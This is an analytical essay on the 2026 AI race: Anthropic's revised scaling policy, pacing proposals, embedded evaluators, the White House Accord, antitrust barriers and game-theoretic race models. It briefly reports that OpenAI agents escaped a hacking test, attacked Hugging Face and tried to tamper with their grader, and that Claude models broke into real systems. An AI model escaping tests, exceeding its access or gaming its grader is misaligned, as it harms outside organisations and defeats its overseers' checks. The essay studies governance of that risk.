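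Anthropic changed its pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In the terms of the prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic feared ending up with S, the payoff for complying while others cheat. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it is unknown whether the old promise would have held.

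Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The old policy required stricter safeguards once a model crossed certain capability thresholds, but the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone, and the federal government had shown little interest in helping. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards leniently enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

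Unclear thresholds also make the pledges harder to enforce. In Weingast's account of England, people act together against a ruler only if they can all recognise a breach. If Anthropic's own staff can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, outsiders can hardly accuse the company of ignoring it.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company plans to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also plans to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. An appendix contains promises that depend on what competitors do.

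| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To show that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
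| A careless competitor is level or close behind | Nothing specific | No promise to |

The last row, which the appendix leaves out, describes the race that prompted the change. The promise in the second row is also hard to trigger, because a single careless competitor cancels it. Even if Anthropic had five competitors, all careful, and an independent 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 33 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about all five. If every company made the same promise, each would have to be careful once all the others were, but none would have to go first. They would be in a coordination game, in which everyone being careful and nobody being careful are both equilibria.

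The research organisation GovAI argued in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Anthropic kept revising the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, retained the appendix on competitors.

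### From promising to pause to promising to pace

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. Pacing means limiting AI development to the speed at which safety work advances, rather than stopping it.

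That month, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and also tried to tamper with the system grading them.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), cited this attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he called for slower development. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. His other reason was that companies were increasingly using AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement). He argued that an extra year or two would allow researchers to make systems much safer before they reached critical levels of capability.

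He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that step, the only promise that didn't require OpenAI to slow down. Elon Musk of xAI replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work.

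### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators address the weakness that Amodei considered most basic, which is that a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving METR access as an embedded evaluator in October. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and it will publish its findings.

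CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

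These terms resulted from bargaining. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The information most useful for judging a model's risks may also be what competitors most want to know.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that six people can't audit a company of this kind and will struggle even to read everything they have access to. OpenAI's experience suggests he is right to worry, because a few visitors could miss problems that companies themselves overlook for months. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its significance until an audit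 in July. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

The companies also choose their evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also says that Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. Accenture, with revenue of around $70 billion a year, hardly depends on this contract but may still want to keep it. A podestà in Genoa faced similar temptations, so the Genoese restricted and audited him.

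METR can publish a warning but can't stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues count this as a failure of control, which they say includes the power to intervene in time to change the outcome. But a published warning could prompt staff, customers or a government to act, much as inspections in China followed reports of CFC-11 emissions.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an outside auditor or evaluator would check this too, and a committee of independent directors would make sure the company fixed any problems. According to a passage quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence'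 accord*, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirement, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord specifies no common method of testing. Two companies could therefore both claim to comply even if their auditors tested for quite different things. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might reduce this problem.

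The Accord doesn't address the speed of AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing oneself. It also has no penalty for staying out. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A company that ignores the Accord loses at most some of the president's goodwill, which is less than the trading privileges a town lost for breaking the Hansa's embargo.

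### The pauses of 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks) for two weeks and delayed work on its next model, Astra. Security concerns are enough to explain this. Continuing without understanding why the agents had attacked would have risked further attacks and lawsuits, so stopping was probably in OpenAI's own interest, whatever its rivals did.

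Anthropic's delays are harder to explain. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described several steps the company had taken alone, including delaying the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the training delay, which had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

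Better security also protects Anthropic's property, since a thief who copied a model would get it without paying to train it. The company also had commercial reasons to talk about safety. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches notes that the prospectus, filed in October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. After the listing, Amodei presented the delay as an example for the industry. The shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, though index funds also had to buy them that day. So the announcement doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic, but the delay may have. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

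Outsiders can't verify the original date or know when the work would otherwise have started. But misleading investors in the prospectus would have exposed Anthropic to legal risk, which is a good reason to believe it moved something. Meanwhile, it kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is absurdly short. If dangerous AI is six generations away, six waits add up to 84 days at most. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months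 over the same six generations. Even this estimate overstates the delay, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

Rivals showed little sign of slowing down in response. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google probably trained them months earlier, so neither the public nor its rivals can easily tell from these releases whether it had slowed its training since September.

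### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The companies could agree on a limit and all slow down together, but in the United States such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, a court could see an agreement to slow down as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation.

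There are precedents for this antitrust risk. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. In 1978 engineers told the Supreme Court that their professional society was right to ban competitive bidding because it would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could argue that they were limiting a danger rather than competition, but their customers would still wait longer for new models and might pay more for them.

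A safety agreement between companies looks much like a cartel to outsiders. The American Conservative argues that pacing AI development would produce a cartel that favours Anthropic, whatever its CEO, Dario Amodei, intends. Historians similarly disagree about whether merchant guilds were cartels.

Competition law also makes such an agreement harder to enforce. To detect cheating, the companies would have to share information about their training plans, which regulators may treat as evidence of collusion. If they jointly refused to deal with a cheat, as medieval merchants did, the boycott might be illegal.

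The law firm Holland & Knight says existing antitrust exemptions offer only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, reduces the legal risk for competitors who do research together, but it is poorly suited to an agreement that each will do less research separately. The firm recommends involving the government and possibly asking Congress for a specific exemption. It also warns about private lawsuits and directors' duties to shareholders.

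Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Trump offered none. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei's November proposal partly avoids the legal problem, because companies that obey a law requiring all of them to wait aren't making an agreement with one another. It would also replace a self-enforcing arrangement with an external enforcer, which again raises Juvenal's question of who guards the guards. Critics have raised this objection, including the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the regulators who would control it.

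### Do the pledges have any force?

The pledges that remain differ in who could notice a breach and what that person could do about it.

| Pledge | What the company gains | Who could notice a breach | Who could respond | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's regular risk reports | Trust from recruits and regulators | Anyone, if a report is late; staff, if it is wrong | Its board, or the public | A new version of the policy |
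| Anthropic's promises that depend on rivals | Safety without falling behind alone | Its own staff, who judge the evidence | Its board | One careless rival, or a new version |
| Access for evaluators | An outsider's word that it keeps its promises | The evaluators | The evaluators, by publishing | The company withdraws access |
| The White House Accord | Good relations with the government | An auditor the company chooses | A committee of its own board | The president or the companies lose interest |
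| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Evidence for Congress that waiting is practical | Its staff, and possibly METR | Its management | Anthropic ends the experiment |

Amodei's argument that the pledges influence companies rests mainly on recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. This gives companies a motive to comply without a court, although the evidence is one executive's account. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits value.

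OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's example within months of its first safety policy, adopting broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and that it applied the stricter safeguards from May 2025. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring companies to publish such frameworks, so some voluntary promises now have an external enforcer.

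Employees can also punish a company by leaving. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, has stayed even though he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and says the company has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. An alarmed researcher won't threaten to leave if he thinks he can do more good inside the company.

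AI companies have a financial incentive to move quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Long-term commitments on that scale make it expensive to leave the equipment idle. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf grants that the concern may be genuine, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and finds that companies' voluntary commitments have the weakest design, even though the most capable systems depend on them.

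The evidence that pledges work comes almost entirely from promises to publish, test or install safeguards. These leave a company free to keep developing AI, and rivals can match them without falling behind. Anthropic made the one clear promise to stop training, but dropped it before it was needed. It seems to have suffered little for this, since it had a record-breaking stock market debut nine months later, though investors are the people least likely to punish a company for refusing to pause.

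Anthropic's training delay could provide a better test. The company has said it will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its security and safety work. Extending it while a rival pulled ahead would be good evidence that the promise matters, because keeping it would put Anthropic at a further disadvantage. If Anthropic resumes training on schedule, outsiders will have trouble telling whether it finished the work.

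## Whether rival AI companies would slow down unforced

No AI company has yet had to decide what to do when all its rivals slow down, so their promises are weak evidence of what they would do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why companies that would all rather slow down might keep racing.

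Models of AI races go back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in which each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The developers can't watch one another or respond, so the model can't show whether fear of a rival's response would hold anyone back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper from September, lets firms change speed at any time.

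### A race against a moving safety threshold

Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research has made manageable, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, the rate at which disasters arrive, may rise as the leader gets further above the threshold. A firm that is behind adds no danger by catching up.

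Until a disaster strikes, a racing firm's progress makes its own profit grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when both race. The effective hazard, λ, summarizes the danger of racing as the constant hazard that would make racing forever, starting from the threshold, worth as much as it is under the actual hazard.

Profits grow at α − β if both firms race, and at g(α − β) if both pace, which means staying level with the threshold. With a discount rate r, a profit that starts at 1 is worth

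racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both pace. If λ is below this cutoff, both firms are better off racing, and either would abandon a pacing arrangement.

A firm that slows down while its rival races loses (1 − g)α of growth, more than if both slowed, because its rival's progress doesn't slow. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will, so pacing is still an equilibrium but racing by both no longer is. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two plans and don't rule out others.

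With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. They depend on the unit of time, which is arbitrary. Fudenberg and Koh use these values with a discount rate of 3. If a firm discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, one unit of time would be thirty years, and the cutoffs would be hazards of about 1.7 and 3.3 per cent a year.

The pacing plan also covers what happens if one firm breaks away. Its rival races until it has caught up, and the leader decides when to wait for it. A firm that breaks away from a tie gains no lasting lead, because its rival sees this and starts racing at once. The race is worth less to both firms than pacing was. The rival responds out of self-interest, since catching up raises its own profit and adds no danger.

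These firms react only to current capabilities and don't remember how each firm reached them. If they could remember, they could also use the fishing villages' plan, pacing until one firm breaks away and then racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, this plan works under the same condition, that pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

### Why a firm that slows down may not be followed

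Suppose the leader has just reached the threshold, is 0.1 units of capability ahead of its rival, and earns profit at a rate of 1,000. If it slows to the speed of safety while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The value of the leader's future then depends on what the rival does next.

| Effective hazard | Race at once | Slow down, and the rival then paces too | Slow down, but the rival races on |
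|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 435 | 370 | 389 |
| 0.9 | 345 | 370 | 340 |
| 1.2 | 313 | 370 | 322 |

Fudenberg and Koh give the 345 and the 340, and the other figures follow from their formulas. At a hazard of 0.3, the leader does best by racing. At 1.2, it does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does. At 0.9, slowing down is better only if the rival then slows down too. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gives up its lead for a short safe period and does slightly worse than if it had raced.

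The rival has the same problem. It will hold back if it expects the leader to keep holding back, and race if it expects the leader to speed up again once they are level. It can't tell which to expect from a slowdown alone, because a leader with either plan could slow down for a while. Firms that start out level are in a worse position, because if one slows down, the other takes the lead and the danger is as great as before.

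The statements Hassabis and Amodei made in January fit this middle range. A profit-seeking executive would prefer a race to a joint slowdown if the effective hazard were below the lower cutoff, and a leader would have a reason to slow down without waiting for the others if it were above the upper one. But executives can make such statements without giving anything up, and these two may care about more than profit. Firms that counted any harm beyond their own lost profits would find pacing easier to sustain than these figures suggest.

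Pacing is much harder to start once firms have raced past the threshold, because their existing models stay dangerous while they wait for safety to catch up. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, two evenly matched firms will wait only if they are no more than about 0.06 units past the threshold. If they are any further past it, the pacing plan has them race forever. Racing firms pull 0.06 units further ahead of safety in an eighth of a unit of time.

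Faster safety research helps because firms have a shorter wait and give up less growth by pacing. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, so a hazard of 0.9 would be well above the upper one.

### Models that rivals can't see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag during which only the developer knows about a model. They assume that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the developer deploys it. A firm that secretly starts racing can race for the whole lag before its rival notices. The rival can't close the resulting lead, because both firms face the same speed limit.

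In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level and pace are each worth 400. A firm that breaks away is worth 345 if its rival notices at once, 382 if the rival notices after a lag of 0.3, and 410 if the lag is 1. Pacing therefore holds only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61. This limit depends heavily on the hazard.

| Effective hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
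|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

A delay in detecting cheating weakened the fishing villages' agreement in the same way, but a village lost its advantage when it stopped overfishing, whereas an AI company keeps the lead it gained in secret. Shortening the delay makes it possible for both companies to slow down but doesn't ensure that they will, because however short the delay, neither company gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race.

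Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release. Rivals would still have to wait for the evaluator to publish, and its reports would need enough detail to show how far the company has got. The assumption that hidden models are harmless is also doubtful, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from one of OpenAI's tests. If hidden models can cause a disaster before they earn anything, secret racing is less profitable than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies, though more dangerous for everyone else.

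*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which each of two firms may learn late that the other has stopped. Stopping is permanent, and a firm that stops creates no further danger. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will want to stop too. If the delay is too long, a firm that stops falls behind while the danger from its rival continues, so both may race until disaster strikes. With a shorter delay, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

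### Three companies and a prize

A market with more than two leading companies may be harder to slow down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories during what he calls the takeoff period, between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. If a disaster happens at any laboratory, all of them lose everything. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

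In Gan's model, laboratories that race each spend half their computing power on capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of disaster. These figures are inputs, not findings. Gan took the length and the risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the incentive to win until racing laboratories would choose to spend half their computing power this way.

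He finds that if the three laboratories followed a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would accept another month of delay whenever it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, their monthly discount rate. A laboratory acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it requires a cut of 0.75 points. Delay also worsens its odds of winning the prize, which raises the required cut by another 7.5 points, to about 8.3, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

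| What the laboratories do | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| All race, with 5% of computing power on safety | 75.0% |
| One almost stops capability research and the others respond | 57% |
| All race, with 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| All follow the common rule, with 5% on safety | 5.8% |
| All follow the common rule, with 25% on safety | 4.1% |

Forcing every laboratory to spend five times as much on safety achieves less than one might expect, because the laboratories respond by racing harder, raising the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, the most the requirement allows. Gan raises the same objection to the White House Accord, whose audits might make companies more careful but would not reduce what they gain by going faster.

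If one laboratory cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent, the share under the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. This achieves 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the common rule would bring. If the first laboratory cuts only to 10 per cent, the others reduce theirs only to 46 per cent.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule wouldn't hold, since each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. But in his model, each laboratory chooses one research share for the entire takeoff and can't change it when a rival cheats. This excludes the kind of response that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so Gan's result applies only when cheating goes unpunished and doesn't show that punishment would fail.

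The common rule is also close to a ban, since it stretches the takeoff to 69 months. It looks so attractive partly because Gan leaves out the laboratories' income during that time and what customers would gain from better models. If the rule could delay the takeoff by no more than a year, the chance of disaster would fall only to 47 per cent. If the risk starts at 25 per cent instead of 75, the rule (without a deadline) lowers it to 3.8 per cent, which is still a large reduction but a much smaller one in percentage points. And if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, laboratories don't settle on 50 per cent however strong the prize is, so the comparison can't start from the same place.

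Two laboratories would spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research, with a 53 per cent risk, while four or five would spend 95 per cent, with an 81 per cent risk. Gan assumes that each new laboratory brings its own computers, and that the industry's total hazard depends on how hard laboratories race, not on how many there are. If each new laboratory added its own hazard, some might race less hard, but the total risk still rose in the cases he calculated.

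His most surprising result is that laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead by hurrying. In practice, companies publish late and keep much secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### Experiments with people and language models

All these results assume that firms correctly calculate what is best for them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a simple racing game for money. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, each of whom played a company competing against one other company.

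In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount:

| | The other player is safe | The other player is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead won 100, or the players split it if they were level. But a winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which he had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

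The game isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma, because two unsafe players earn more per round than two safe ones (R is 2 and C is 1). Playing safe helps only by protecting the prize, and a little cheating hardly endangers it. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who are always safe expect 59 each. If one is unsafe once, that player has a 90 per cent chance of winning the whole prize and expects about 99.

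Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. A separate test of people's taste for gambling also didn't predict how they played.

The findings in the title come from analyses that the researchers chose afterwards. The best-supported finding is that when participants had just played safe and were level with their rival, their odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times higher if the rival had played unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After both had played safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to turn unsafe, but this was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played unsafe themselves, the pattern seems, if anything,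 to have been the reverse.

The experiment supports the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another. It is weaker evidence about a shared catastrophe, because an unsafe player risked only their own winnings, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model ends both firms' profits. Participants also had no staff, regulator or shareholders, and the race lasted only about nine rounds.

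In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven language models with 340 of the human sequences from the same game.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but an average doesn't show how much individuals vary. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

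It is also unclear how well a language model follows the game. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. When the two choices were renamed P and Q, the story that Pham and colleagues used to present the game affected how the model played only if P was the safe choice.

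In races with three to five players, falling behind had no consistent effect on how safely the models acted. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. With a prompt describing a bolder executive, it made them 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. These models are a poor substitute for a company's managers, though the managers may be no easier to predict.

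Theory was no better at predicting what people did. In a model in which players copy successful strategies, unsafe play falls from 98 per cent to 2 per cent as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90. Real participants hardly reacted to this change, and Fernández Domingos and Han could match their behaviour only by adding a lot of randomness to the model. If executives respond as little to risk, even a hazard above Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff might not slow anyone down.

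### Disagreement about the danger

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on how dangerous racing is, but AI companies don't. Suppose one firm puts the effective hazard at 0.3, its rival puts it at 0.9, and each knows the other's estimate. The first firm has no reason to pace, while the second would pace with a rival that shared its view. But if the second firm is the leader in the earlier example, it makes 340 by slowing down while its rival races and 345 by racing, so it races too. If it believed the hazard was 1.2, it would slow down and let its rival catch up, and the rival would then carry the frontier past the threshold.

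Doubt about the other firm's judgement can have the same effect as disagreement. In one version of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium has them racing until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to the end are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

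When rival firms trust each other moderately, better information about whether the other has stopped can make them less likely to stop. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when firms learn of each other's actions even faster. A good inspection scheme might therefore produce less restraint than either a poor one or an excellent one.

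Fast growth in profits also favours racing. If a company's own progress raises its profit at 100 per cent a year, a racing rival lowers it at 50 per cent, and safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, the cutoffs are hazards of 25 and 50 per cent a year. A company could therefore think a disaster quite likely within a few years and still prefer to race. However, the model is less reliable here because it assumes that firms discount the future faster than their profits grow when both race, which in this example requires a discount rate above 50 per cent a year. Without that assumption, racing forever would be worth an infinite amount.

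### Who moves the safety threshold?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do, but AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. A company that improved safety would protect its rivals as well, so each would have some reason to leave the work to the others.

The benefits of delay depend on safety research continuing. In Gan's model, a year of safety work at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If safety research taught nobody anything, delay would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and even laboratories under a common rule wouldn't slow down. But when Gan made safety research more productive, the laboratories sped up, which cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain in safety.

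Safety research may also make models more capable. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes funding this research with a fee on cooperation between the racing companies, but finds that the scheme fails if too much of the research contributes to capabilities.

Anthropic's fear that it couldn't do safety research if it fell behind raises another difficulty. If researchers can learn how to control advanced models only by working with them, pacing also slows the threshold's advance. Suppose that safety advances at 0.5 while the firms in the first example race, but at only 0.25 while they pace. The lower cutoff then rises from 0.5 to 0.75. At a constant hazard of 0.6, the firms could have sustained pacing before, but now both would rather race.

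## A pause agreement between the United States and China

A government can make all its AI companies slow down at once, so that none of them has to go first. It can't make foreign companies slow down, and no court or stronger state can do it for them. Most frontier AI development happens in the United States and China, so each might keep racing for fear of the other even if both would rather slow down.

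### The prize against the danger

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this problem with four numbers in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to safety. AGI is worth A to the country that develops it first and B to the other, which can still adopt it later. If only one country accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of developing AGI first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

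Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. If both countries hold back, they have equal chances of winning, so each expects a payoff of 6. If only one accelerates, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − c, or 7.6 − c, and the other expects 4.4 − c. If both accelerate, each expects 6 − c.

| A country's expected payoff | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates and the other holds back (T) | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both hold back (C) | 6 | 6 |
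| Both accelerate (R) | 5 | 4 |
| It holds back and the other accelerates (S) | 3.4 | 2.4 |

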